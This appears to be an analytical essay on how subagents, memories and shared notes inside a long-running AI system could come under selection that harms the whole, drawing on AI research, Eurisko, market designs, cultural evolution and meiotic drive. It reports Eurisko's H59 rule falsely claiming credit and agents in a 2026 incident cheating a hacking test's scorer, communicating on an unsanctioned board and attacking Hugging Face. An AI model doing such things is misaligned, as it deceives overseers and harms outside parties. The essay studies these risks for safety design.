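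Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Many experiments use LoRA, which takes less compute than full training because it leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained the full network. Transfer also depended on context. In one test, a student said "wolf" 50.4 percent of the time when the opening instructions matched those used in training, but 12.9 percent of the time without them. However, Tang and colleagues did observe transfer with full training, and so did *Subliminal Steering* (2026), which gave the teacher its preference in a different way. The claim that LoRA causes the effect therefore looks too strong, but the sensitivity to context is a good reason not to assume that every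 trait will spread this way.

Subliminal learning matters to the guardian because it could pass traits from one forecaster to the next. If the forecasters all descend from one base model, a new one might inherit alarmism from gauge numbers that nobody would think to filter. Unlike a love of owls, alarmism would give the forecaster an advantage with the scheduler. Using unrelated base models for successive forecasters would weaken the inheritance but not eliminate it.

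A model might acquire a trait even without a teacher model to pass it on. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, started with truly random numbers and estimated how learning from each one would shift a model's favourite animal. By excluding selected numbers from the training signal, they changed the animal the model named. The result is preliminary, and they chose the numbers deliberately. But it raises the possibility that a rule for discarding "unhelpful" training data could shift a model's values even if all the remaining data was harmless.

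### Weights that keep moving

Many small updates can move a model far from where it started, even if no trait gains an advantage. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compared three ways of teaching a 48-layer language model seven tasks, one after another. The first method kept retraining a single LoRA add-on, the second trained a new add-on for each task and merged it into the network, and the third updated only a built-in memory table.

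Wu then measured how much the model's internal responses to general mathematics and code had changed. The single add-on changed the responses to mathematics by 97 percent and to code by 39 percent, compared with 64 and 35 percent for the merged add-ons and 26 and 15 percent for the memory table. Under both LoRA methods, the drift kept growing from task to task. With the memory table, it reached 25 percent after the first task and stayed there.

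Movement inside a network doesn't necessarily mean its goals have changed, and seven tasks are a tiny sample of what the guardian would learn. Still, a model whose drift levels off is much easier to inspect than one that moves further with every task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that a change in a model's parameters can alter its behaviour anywhere, not only on the task that prompted the update. It describes a case where only certain tendencies had shifted, so a single overall score would have missed the change.

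Wu recommends that systems which learn for a long time keep the main network fixed and write new knowledge only into the table, where engineers can inspect and reverse each change. In the guardian, this would stop selection among the learned circuits, because updates could no longer strengthen or weaken them. But everything the guardian learned over a thousand years would accumulate in the table, and the competition for influence would move there.

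## Inspecting internal markets and credit systems

Circuits in a network compete for influence by accident, but the guardian's designers might also make its parts compete on purpose, by giving each subagent a budget to bid for computing time. A central scheduler can't easily determine how urgent a million different jobs are, because the relevant facts are scattered among the subprocesses doing the jobs. The flood planner has the best information about whether another hour of computing would improve the evacuation plan, and if it has to spend part of its budget on that hour, it has a reason not to request time it doesn't need.

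Funded subagents meet Lewontin's conditions more clearly than the guardian's other parts do, so an inspector needs to find out exactly what earns them funding.

### Programs that pay rent

Miller and Drexler (1988) made the fullest early proposal in *Markets and Computation*. They called their approach "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace. They compared an ordinary operating system to a central planner and expected computers to become too complex for central planning. In an agoric system, programs own blocks of memory and slices of processor time, which they can trade. A program that provides a service charges enough to cover its own costs, so the final user pays for everything the request consumed. Prices give each program a measure of demand for a resource across the rest of the system, without anyone having to collect that information centrally.

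The scheme depends on boundaries between programs. No program can read or alter another's contents. A program can contact another only if it created that program, was given access by its own creator, or received access in a message from a program that already had it. Programs also can't forge currency. A computer can make theft impossible rather than only punishing it, as human societies do.

Miller and Drexler's example of a system without such ownership is the round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal share of the processor. With ten processes, each gets a tenth. If one of them starts nine copies of itself, it and its copies get ten of the nineteen shares, or 53 percent. The scheduler rewards self-copying even when the copies do nothing useful. If processes had to buy their time, the copies would have to share the original's budget.

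*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposes auctions for processor time, in which bids rise automatically so that every task eventually runs. It also proposes a system of negotiated storage, in which programs pay rent for memory and can pay a retainer to keep another program there. A program that nobody pays for loses its place in memory. Programs can use the same prices for smaller decisions, such as whether to store a flood map or recompute it on request. If recomputing the map costs 40 units and there are three requests an hour, storing it is worthwhile at any rent below 120 units an hour.

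Simple programs can manage this sort of trade. Miller and Drexler cite auctions run by Spencer Star, in which programs with simple decision rules traded about as efficiently as people had in similar experiments. But every sale takes work, such as negotiation and accounting, so they expected small programs to group into "firms" that don't trade internally. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes that even large technology companies, which solve planning problems with millions of variables, show little sign of replacing their internal planning with markets. A superintelligence might not need a market either, but it would still have to decide which parts had earned more resources, and many of the problems below arise from that decision rather than from trade.

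### Service instead of predation

In *Comparative Ecology*, a companion paper, Miller and Drexler argue that a market is a safer place for programs to evolve than an artificial jungle. Their argument relies on evolutionarily stable strategies, which no other strategy can invade once they are common. Animals can take food by force, so the stable strategy in nature is "teeth and armor", and predators and prey devote many resources to both. In an ideal market, force is impossible and a program can get resources only by offering something another program wants, so the stable strategy is to be productive as a seller and wary as a buyer. Producers still compete, but to serve customers. The claim is about which kind of relationship dominates, since nature also has cooperation and markets also have fraud.

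Miller and Drexler present many of these points as hypotheses to test. They also list problems that unbreakable property rights don't solve, including fraud, monopoly and public goods, which benefit even those who haven't paid for them. They thought public goods might matter little in computing because nobody had yet proposed a strong example, but the guardian's asteroid-deflection planner would be one. It might have no customers for centuries. Every other part benefits from having the planner ready, but each does better if some other part pays the retainer. Without a subsidy, the planner would lose its place in memory, while flood forecasters with customers every week prospered.

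They also expected computational markets to avoid anything like pollution, since every processor and block of memory would have an owner and the programs would sell only information. But the guardian's parts also open dams and close roads. If the dam program floods a suburb, it harms people who took no part in any trade.

A more basic difficulty is that Miller and Drexler wanted their programs to evolve. Human companies hardly evolve, according to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, because they vary and succeed unequally but can't copy themselves. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. In the "direct market" of *Comparative Ecology*, a successful program can buy more processing power and make slightly varied copies of itself. Miller and Drexler count this as an advantage, since good methods would spread faster than they do among companies.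 In the guardian, this copying would supply the heredity that human markets lack, and profitable but harmful methods would spread just as fast as good ones.

### The rule that took credit

Eurisko, a discovery program from the early 1980s, gave each concept a score called Worth, from 0 to 1000, but had no currency. It stored its rules of thumb in the same form as its other concepts, so rules could examine, change and create other rules (Lenat 1983, *EURISKO*). When several rules might apply to a task, Eurisko tended to prefer those with higher Worth.

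The scores could work well. Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets of spaceships for a war game, and its fleets won national tournaments in 1981 and 1982. Energy guns began with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be invulnerable to them.

One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't at first see what made the rule so good. After monitoring it, he found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. H59 could raise its own Worth this way because its Worth depended on a record it could edit, whereas the energy guns couldn't change the results of the battles that determined theirs.

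Retellings differ. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the rule inserting its name into the records of the most valuable new concepts, while *Comparative Ecology* says it claimed credit for other heuristics. Lenat doesn't report that the rule killed the program, although some later versions say it did. He found this sort of cheating hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rules couldn't modify it.

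The story of the program's death may come from a second bug. During one experiment, Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. This rule was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that the program deleted. *Comparative Ecology* also reports that Eurisko consistently entered infinite loops when Lenat ran it for long periods, which is another possible source of the story.

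H59 is good evidence that a part can gain credit without earning it, even when nobody has designed it to cheat. It is weaker evidence of internal selection, because Lenat caught it early and doesn't report that it left copies or displaced better rules. According to Johnson, Lenat ran Eurisko overnight and weeded out mistakes as he read the results in the morning. Researchers may now be able to study how Eurisko behaves over longer periods without those corrections. In 2023, White_Flame described finding the original files in a public archive in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, and seveno4's *EURISKO* provides a version that runs on current computers.

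### Money that no part can create

Lenat's protected code solved his immediate problem, but *Comparative Ecology* points out that the protection is complete only if it covers every rule that assigns Worth, and protected rules can't adapt to new circumstances. If some rules that assign Worth are left unprotected, two rules can raise each other's scores.

Miller and Drexler's solution is to replace scores with a currency that no part can create. Suppose two subagents do no useful work but praise each other in every round. If praise adds 10 points to a score, each has 1,000 points after 100 rounds. Now suppose each starts with 100 units of money instead, pays the other 10 units per round and pays 1 unit for computing time. Their payments to each other cancel out, but the computing charges bankrupt both after 100 rounds. A ring of a thousand such subagents would also go bankrupt, even if no inspector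 found it, because a group can gain money only from outside itself.

This is an improvement on Eurisko's scores, but it doesn't prevent every kind of false credit. A judge that spends somebody else's money can still take kickbacks. If it awards 100 units from a central fund to a useless subagent and gets 10 back, both are richer even though no one has created any money. *Comparative Ecology* anticipates kickbacks in systems like Eurisko and suggests that judges act as investors. A judge that backed a useless subagent would then lose its own money.

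Conserved money also doesn't help if the outside funder pays for the wrong thing. Miller and Drexler say that programs in such a system will adapt to whatever criteria the funder uses. They expected the ultimate funders to be people, who would stop paying for services that didn't help them. If the guardian's scheduler is the funder and pays for reported danger, parts that exaggerate danger will earn money without breaking the market's rules.

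### Holland's bucket brigade

The learning classifier systems that John Holland introduced in 1976 have a simple internal economy. Each rule specifies an action for some condition. When several rules match a situation, they bid part of their strength, which works like capital, for the chance to act. The rules that won on the previous step share the current winners' pooled bids equally. The rule that produces the final output receives any reward from outside. A genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the stronger ones, and these new rules tend to replace the weaker ones.

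Suppose the guardian uses three such rules in sequence during an outbreak. The first detects unusual hospital admissions, the second orders tests, and the third starts vaccination and earns a reward of 100 if it succeeds. Each rule bids a tenth of its strength. In the long run, all three reach a strength of 1,000, and each passes 100 units back to the rule before it. The first rule then receives full credit, even though it acted two steps before the reward.

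Strength takes time to reach the early rules in a chain. If all three rules start with almost none, then after the system has successfully handled ten outbreaks, the third has a strength of 651, the second 264 and the first only 70. If the system replaces rules with a probability inversely proportional to their strength, it is about nine times as likely to discard the first rule, which detects outbreaks, as the third, which starts vaccination. The disparity would be greater in longer chains. The parts that give the earliest warnings, which a guardian needs most, would be the most likely to be removed.

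Equal sharing can also reward parasites. Suppose a fourth rule always wins alongside the second but does nothing useful. The third rule's payment of 100 now splits into two payments of 50, and both recipients settle at a strength of 500. Because their strengths are equal, the genetic algorithm is as likely to breed from the useless rule as from the one that orders the tests. Money is already conserved in this example, so conservation doesn't remove the parasite. The system would have to pay only the rule whose output the next rule actually used, and that rule may be hard to identify with learned models.

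### Accuracy and thrift

Even if nobody cheats, a market doesn't necessarily favour the parts that serve the whole best. One hopeful argument, which economists call market selection, is that traders with accurate beliefs will take money from the rest until they dominate the market. A simple betting market shows where this argument works and where it fails.

Suppose that each day the guardian's forecasters bet on whether a river will rise, and that the true chance is 0.6. One forecaster believes that the chance is 0.6 and another believes it is 0.5. Each divides its whole budget between "rise" and "no rise" according to its belief. When the river rises, the accurate forecaster's budget grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, relative to the other's. When the river doesn't rise, the relative factor is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. In 500 rounds the river should rise about 300 times, so if the two start with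 equal budgets, the ratio between them becomes

1.2³⁰⁰ × 0.8²⁰⁰ ≈ 23,600.

The accurate forecaster ends up with practically all the money.

But this assumes that both forecasters reinvest everything. Suppose the accurate one spends 4 percent of its budget each round on the guardian's wider purposes, such as checking river gauges that other departments rely on, while the other spends 1 percent. Each round now also multiplies the ratio by 0.96/0.99, a loss of about 3 percent, which outweighs the gain of about 2 percent from accuracy. Over 500 rounds this factor shrinks to about one in 4.8 million, and the less accurate forecaster finishes with about 200 times as much money.

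Thrift matters even more when forecasters' beliefs are closer together. A forecaster that believes the chance is 0.59 is ten times closer to the truth than one that believes 0.5, but its disadvantage is nearly a hundred times smaller, at about 0.02 percent per round. It can offset this by contributing slightly less to anything that doesn't increase its own budget. In a mature market where most forecasters are already quite accurate, the main remaining pressure may therefore be to contribute less. A forecaster could gain this advantage just by lacking the code for checking other departments' gauges.

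The designers could weaken this pressure by limiting what money can buy. Suppose winning bets gives a forecaster more weight in the guardian's estimate of flood risk, but no computing time, no copies and no control over dams. It could spend its winnings only on further bets, so it couldn't get ahead by contributing less, and would gain influence only by being accurate. However, a forecast can still affect the event it predicts. A forecaster that bets on a town being empty tomorrow might win because the guardian believes the forecast and evacuates the town. Such a market should only cover questions whose answers don't depend on what the guardian does with the forecast.

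### Credit for rare events

All these systems need results to reward, and the guardian would have few results of the most important kind. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The business has one bit of information, a yes or no, with which to judge perhaps billions of decisions.

The same reasoning limits how quickly the guardian can find a fault. Identifying one faulty subprocess among a million requires about 20 bits of information. If each major epidemic gives the guardian only a yes-or-no result, it needs at least 20 epidemics to find the fault, even under ideal conditions. With one major epidemic every thirty years, that would take 600 years.

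The essay suggests that many systems combine a slow but reliable outer test with faster learning inside it. Evolution, for example, produced brains that can correct mistakes within a lifetime, rather than leaving every correction to natural selection. The inner process can go wrong, but the outer test eventually removes organisms or companies in which it goes badly wrong. A guardian without rivals has no such outer test. Bankruptcy among its subagents isn't a substitute, because the guardian's own rules determine which of them go bankrupt.

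Simulation would provide more feedback. The guardian could replay past floods with one forecaster removed and reward that forecaster according to how much worse the outcome was. This would expose a parasite in the bucket brigade at once, because removing it would change nothing. But if two forecasters gave the same correct warning, removing either one would also change nothing, so both would earn zero and the guardian might lose both. Removing random groups of forecasters would reveal the value of the pair but take more computing time. The guardian also can't learn much from simulations about a disease unlike any it has seen.

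### Choices for the designer

A designer who still wants an internal market has to decide first which resources to sell. Auctions suit routine work, where a slow answer does little harm and demand changes every hour. They are less suitable for emergencies, because a subagent that had earned many credits by forecasting floods could outbid a newly created epidemic planner just when the planner needed the processors. Reserving some capacity for emergencies would prevent this, but somebody then has to decide what counts as an emergency, and subagents would benefit if their own work counted.

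Savings involve a similar trade-off. The asteroid planner needs money to survive centuries without customers, but unlimited saving rewards parts for contributing as little as possible. A central fund could pay the planner a fixed retainer that it can't save or pass on. The retainer should depend on regular tests of the planner's ability. Otherwise, a planner that never faces an asteroid could lose that ability and keep its income.

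If a copy inherits its predecessor's budget, the stingy forecaster's lead keeps growing through its successors. If the guardian let budgets carry over for at most 50 rounds, that lead would still reach about 1.7 to 1. The same limit would hold an accurate forecaster's lead over equally generous ones to about 2.7 to 1, so the designer would lose some useful information about which parts are good. Letting successors inherit a record of past accuracy without the budget would preserve much of this information, as long as they couldn't edit the record as H59 did.

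Credit rules need the most care. Reimbursing forecasters for work that benefits other departments would remove the penalty for generosity in the betting example, but it would also reward subagents that invented expenses. An independent part would have to check the claims, and it shouldn't earn more by approving them. The designer should also prefer to pay for results that the guardian's own actions can't change. River levels upstream of any dam are a good basis for paying flood forecasters, because evacuating the town doesn't change them. Paying fairly for preventing an epidemic is much harder, because the guardian can't observe how many people would have fallen ill without its intervention and would have to rely on estimates from the same forecasters it is trying to pay.

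## Inspecting memory and shared text for ideas that spread themselves

Most of the guardian's subprocesses would run for minutes or days and then end, so much of what they learned would reach their successors as notes, plans and summaries. Later instances would read these texts, act on them and write new ones. If some sentences were more likely than others to reappear in the new texts, the guardian's stock of advice could change even if no subagent gained money and no training altered a model's weights.

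### Memes

Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for anything that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, explains that Dawkins wanted a second example to show that Darwin's theory applies to more than genes, and that drawing an analogy with genes wasn't his main aim.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett emphasised the question of who benefits when a meme spreads. Sometimes nobody seems to. Blackmore describes Hofhuis and Boudry's study of the witch trials in the German city of Trier, where the persecutors made no profit, the trials were expensive and whole communities suffered. The researchers concluded that the beliefs about witches survived because they were good at spreading, and had come to look designed to spread although nobody had designed them.

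Dennett defines a unit as the smallest element that copies itself reliably and often, which may be four notes of a symphony rather than the whole work. This definition is also useful to an inspector, because a single phrase might spread through thousands of notes in the guardian's memory that have nothing else in common.

How accurately a meme spreads depends on what people copy. Blackmore contrasts musicians who learn a tune by ear, and pass on each other's mistakes, with listeners who download the same recording, so that damage to one copy doesn't affect the next. A subprocess of an AI can likewise quote a note exactly, or summarise it and pass on any mistakes in the summary.

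Blackmore conjectures that digital information may be turning into a third replicator, after genes and memes, as machines copy, vary and select it without human control. Computers have copied files exactly for decades, but exact copying provides only heredity, not variation or selection. Language models make the idea more plausible because they also rewrite what they copy and choose what to read next.

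### Copied or rebuilt

The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that most culture doesn't spread by copying. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), he argues that very similar items can be linked by an unbroken chain of causes and still not be a case of inheritance. For example, suppose people redraw a picture one after another. A random scribble looks less like the original at every step, but a slightly crooked five-pointed star keeps coming out as a star, because people recognise it and draw the star they already know.

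The 2010 blog post *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* quotes Sperber's three conditions for true replication. The original must cause the new item, the two must be similar in relevant respects, and the information that makes them similar must come from the original. The star fails the third condition.

Dawkins instead sees the star as a case where recognising a familiar shape makes copying more accurate. Boudry offers a more practical distinction between a message that triggers something the receiver already knew and one that gives the receiver new information. Only the second is replication, even if the receiver needs a lot of prior knowledge to understand it. Engineers could apply this test to an AI more easily than anthropologists can apply it to people, because they could start a fresh instance of the model, withhold the note and see whether the instance writes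 the same thing anyway.

Culture often stays stable even when people rebuild ideas instead of copying them. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) explains that when many people change an idea in the same direction, its versions converge on a stable form, called an attractor. The paper's example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin. In its model, each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. Each use of the Latin-sounding pronunciation also leads to four uses of the English-sounding one, but each use of the English-sounding one leads to only 0.1 uses of the Latin-sounding one. The English-sounding pronunciation therefore grows from 0.1 percent of uses to 86 percent, although it is no better at reproducing itself. The paper treats selection as the special case where a type becomes common mainly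 because it produces more of its own type.

Attraction could change the guardian's memory much faster than selection. Suppose the guardian rewrites its notes once a month, and each rewrite turns 10 percent of the precise notes into general warnings and 1 percent of the general warnings into precise notes. Every note has exactly one successor, so no note has an advantage. If the memory starts with no general warnings, they make up half of it after seven months and level off at 91 percent. If engineers replaced every warning with a precise note, warnings would again make up half of the memory after seven months. A phrase that had spread by selection from a single odd note would not return until the same accident happened again. How quickly something returns after a purge is therefore good evidence of how it spread.

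In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) describe a dispute in cultural evolution over whether transmission mainly preserves variants, so that selection can act on them, or mainly transforms them. For an AI, the answer may differ between folders, depending on whether the system quotes or summarises.

### The life of one note

Suppose a river gauge at a mill jams in a storm, and the subprocess monitoring it stores this note: "The mill gauge read 20 centimetres low in the March storm. When in doubt, assume the water is higher than the gauges show."

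Memory systems often fetch the notes whose wording is closest to the question. The note's first sentence matches questions about the mill, but its second matches almost any question about a flood. The note's wording therefore affects how many later subprocesses read it.

Suppose a planner follows the note's advice and evacuates a village early because of a possible flood. If the flood comes, the advice looks wise, and if it doesn't, the log still records a success because nobody drowned. A system that ranks notes by the results of the decisions they informed would move this one up in either case.

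A program that condenses old notes drops the details about the mill and the storm and keeps the general rule. The shorter version matches even more questions, and its readers can't tell that the rule is based on one jammed instrument.

The planner stores a report that gives the rule as its reason for evacuating. The memory now contains the rule twice, and a subprocess that retrieves both texts may treat them as independent evidence.

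Whether the rule spreads depends on how many successors each note leaves before the system deletes it. Suppose one reader in ten restates the note in a new one, and the system keeps notes for three years. With two readers a year, the precise sentence leaves 0.6 successors on average and eventually disappears, while the general rule, with ten readers a year, leaves three and spreads, at least until its copies start to take readers from each other. Engineers could estimate these numbers from retrieval logs.

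They would have to subtract the restatements that would have happened anyway, since a cautious model might write "assume the water is higher" without having read it. Unusual mistakes are better evidence of copying. If the storm was really in April, and "March" keeps appearing in later notes, those notes almost certainly derive from the first one. The absence of the mistake is weaker evidence that a note wasn't copied, because readers correct errors as they copy. Claidière and colleagues give the example of a student who corrects a lecturer's spelling while taking notes.

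### Chains without competition

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) measured attraction with selection almost completely excluded. A language model rewrote a text written by a person and passed the result to a new instance, which did the same, for 50 steps. Each text had exactly one successor, so no text could spread at another's expense, and any consistent drift had to come from how the models rewrote what they received.

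The team used six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks, with five chains for each combination. The tasks were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, and to continue it. For properties such as toxicity and length, the team then fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × starting value.

The attractor's position is *I*/(1 − *s*), and its strength is 1 − *s*. If *I* were 300 characters and *s* were 0.4, texts would converge on a length of 500 characters with a strength of 0.6.

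The slope *s* also measures heredity, much like the slope biologists use to compare offspring with parents. At a strength of 1, the starting text does not predict where that property ends up. Small losses compound along a chain. If each rewrite preserved 98 percent of the differences between texts, copying would look almost perfect in a one-step test, but only 36 percent of the differences would remain after 50 steps.

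Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero, so attraction isn't necessarily harmful. Open-ended tasks produced stronger attractors than rephrasing did. Some models lengthened texts on average, while others shortened them. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B looked less toxic than Llama3-8B after one step, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic after nine. Someone who tested only a single rewrite could therefore choose the wrong model to rewrite the guardian's notes.

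*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment with one chain of 50 agents, found that stories changed in bursts, with some stretches of the chain passing a story on unaltered and others revising it. That result is preliminary, and the models in both experiments are now old, so the positions of their attractors are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful. If every department of the guardian used the same model to condense its notes, their notes would tend to drift in the same direction, and comparing notes between departments wouldn't reveal the drift.

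### Agents that learn from their own records

Shao and colleagues found that self-training made models less safe. They also tested agents that changed their notes, tools or procedures while the underlying model stayed fixed. One coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and drew strategies from its earlier attempts. Using these strategies lowered its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4 to 54.4 percent and raised the attack success rate from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

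The memory must have caused the change, but this doesn't show that any idea in it had spread. Any long set of coding tips might make the model more likely to write code and less likely to refuse. Giving the model equally long tips written by people would help test this.

A simulated customer-service agent provides a better candidate for an idea that spread. The team ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This could be a self-reinforcing loop, in which remembering a refund leads to another refund, another high rating and another memory of success.

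However, the collapse alone doesn't show that such memories multiplied, because a single memory that the agent retrieved every time would have the same effect. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to count the refund memories and check which earlier ones the agent had read before creating each one.

Memories of success can influence a model's choices. In 40 cases with hand-written histories, leading models repeated a previously successful action against the interests of users or others more than 60 percent of the time. Without the histories, they never chose that action. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8 to 51.4 percent. Because researchers wrote the memories, the test measures how strongly memories affect behaviour, not how they arise.

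Heredity is easier to establish for tools, because an agent that saves a program can reuse it exactly. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, in which the first task invited the agent to write a tool and the second could make a flaw in that tool dangerous. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. In about half of these failures the tool was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Reusing a flawed tool carried its flaw into the second task, but the tools didn't compete, so the study showed heredity without differential spread.

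Selection clearly did operate in the experiment on procedures. A program called AFlow revised the steps a coding agent followed, scored each version on programming problems and used the scores to guide further revisions over 20 iterations. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The winning procedure looked harmless because it only generated three answers and chose among them. But the final step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which could be the more harmful one when the request was harmful. Selecting for good code had weakened safety as a side effect, much as the guardian's scheduler produced alarmists by selecting for reported danger.

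### Personas carried between chats

Outside the laboratory, people have apparently helped AI-written text spread. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, searched hundreds and perhaps thousands of possible accounts, mostly on Reddit. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes people posting on behalf of AIs that claim to be sentient and promote a quasi-religious ideology about "The Spiral" and recursion. According to *Persona Parasitology*, the personas spread between users and models partly through texts known as "seeds" and "spores". A seed could reproduce if pasting it into a new chat brought back the same persona, and that persona encouraged its user to post more seeds.

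But these personas may be more like the star than the scribble. Many of the users were talking to similar models, and a model that tends towards spirals in long, open-ended chats would produce them with or without a seed. To separate the two explanations, someone could start matched chats with and without a seed and check whether the persona's distinctive details appear only in the chats that had one. Showing selection would also require evidence that some seeds spread further than others because of their wording. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern, so the collection can show that the pattern recurs, but not how common it is or which seeds spread further.

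One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objected that the users might believe they were helping fellow sentient beings, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism, not parasitism. That is a reasonable objection to the word "parasitic", but it isn't evidence against selection. Texts could spread because they inspire kindness, just as chain letters can spread by promising good luck to the sender's friends.

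### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The largest known exchange of text among agents that were supposed to be isolated took place at OpenAI in July 2026. Three investigators spent six days at the company and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the report found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

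At least two things seem to have spread, one of which was technical knowledge. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had found a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, and that they then spent days working together on ways to make its scorer accept the cheat. An agent that learned such a method from the board instead of working it out alone received something new, so this was replication by Boudry's standard. Messages on a board can also outlast the agents that post them, so a method could reach agents that started later.

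The other was participation in the group's effort. Readers in the online discussion of the report noted that some agents recruited others, particularly those that had nearly used up their budgets or considered their own attempts spoiled. This looks like social influence, but the agents also had much in common from the start. One reader said a single model accounted for 95 percent of the activity. All or nearly all of the agents had been working on ExploitGym, where an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Hundreds of similar agents with the same frustrating task might have made similar choices even without recruitment. The agents weren't completely uniform, though, since one read about the attack, judged it malicious and decided to stay out of it.

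The obvious test would be to give the same model the same task with and without the recruiting messages, but the investigators couldn't run it because OpenAI had restricted access to the main model after the incident. They also focused on a single week. The most likely explanation is therefore that the agents copied methods from one another and joined in partly because of the messages and partly because of shared dispositions.

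Selection among the messages is possible but unproven. We can't tell from the totals whether some messages left more successors because of what they contained. Researchers with the full archive could look for unusual errors and trace them from post to post. They would need to authenticate the records first because, according to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

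## Comparing with genomes and bodies

Animals and plants are the best-studied examples of wholes whose parts can evolve in ways that harm the whole. A genome contains thousands of genes, almost all of which reach the next generation only if the body they help to build reproduces. A body can contain trillions of cells, most of which leave no descendants outside it. Genes and cells sometimes spread at the organism's expense, and biologists have learned a good deal about which defences work against this.

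### A gene that gets more than half

A mouse has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and each sperm or egg receives one of the two. Meiosis, the cell division that makes sperm and eggs, normally gives both copies an equal chance of being passed on. When the chances are equal, a gene can spread only by luck or by helping its carriers leave more offspring. In meiotic drive, a gene gets into more than half of a carrier's offspring, so it can spread even if it harms its carriers.

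One well-known driver is the t-haplotype of house mice, a block of genes on chromosome 17 that mice inherit as a unit. In a male with one copy, half of the sperm carry the block. Its genes impair the tails of all the developing sperm, but the sperm that carry it also make an antidote, so mainly the sperm without the block swim badly. As a result, 90 to 100 percent of the male's offspring inherit it (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026, *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*). Females pass it to the usual half of their offspring. With most variants of the block, an embryo that inherits two copies dies.

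The block spreads quickly while it is rare. When fathers pass it to 90 percent of their offspring and mothers to 50 percent, carriers pass it to an average of 70 percent instead of 50, so the proportion of carriers grows by 40 percent per generation. If one mouse in a thousand carried it at first, half the population would carry it after about 23 generations. By then, carriers often mate with each other, so many embryos inherit two copies.

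Bruck (1957), in *Male segregation ratio advantage as a factor in maintaining lethal alleles*, modelled the balance between these two effects. Suppose that mice mate at random in a very large population, and that a fraction *m* of a male carrier's working sperm contain the block. The proportion of living mice that carry it then settles at

1 − √((1 − *m*) / *m*).

If *m* is 0.9, two-thirds of the mice are carriers. Each carrier has one copy of the block and one ordinary version, so the block's frequency is one third. *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) gives the same value for Bruck's model. At this frequency, a fifth of all embryos die because they have two copies. The block persists even though the mice would be better off without it.

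### Why wild mice carry it less often

In real populations, 0 to about 30 percent of mice are carriers. To find out why so few are, Manser, König and Lindholm (2020) studied a closely monitored wild population in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*. A model in which each female mates with one male predicted that 66 percent of newborns would carry the block, but only 11.8 percent of 3,126 newborns did.

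The best explanation is that many females mate with several males. Of 682 litters, 47 percent had more than one father. A driver that disables half of a male's sperm puts him at a disadvantage against other males. In laboratory trials, carriers competing with an ordinary male fathered only about 11 percent of the offspring. In the team's model, the block dies out if more than 58 percent of females mate with several males. The team estimates the true rate at 61 percent, but the margins of error overlap, so the block might also persist at a low level.

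The team found no evidence that the driver had led females to mate with more males, so this brake may be a side effect of mating habits that mice already had. It also depends on competition between whole males. The guardian has no rivals, so a part that damaged it would face no such penalty.

### The parliament of genes

A genome can also suppress a driver from within. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh argued that a selfish gene harms most of the other genes in the same body, because they depend on that body's offspring. Selection therefore favours mutations that suppress the selfish gene, and these can occur at many other places in the genome. Leigh compared the genome to a "parliament of genes", in which the majority can overrule the selfish few.

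Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested the argument with mathematical models and simulations. In their main model, a selfish gene increases its own transmission by distorting a trait, such as the proportion of daughters. A suppressor gene can silence it but slightly harms the individual, and spreads if it does less harm than the distortion. Weak distorters therefore persist but do little damage, while suppressors eliminate strong ones, usually removing the strongest fastest. Selection also tends to make weak distorters stronger, until a suppressor can spread.

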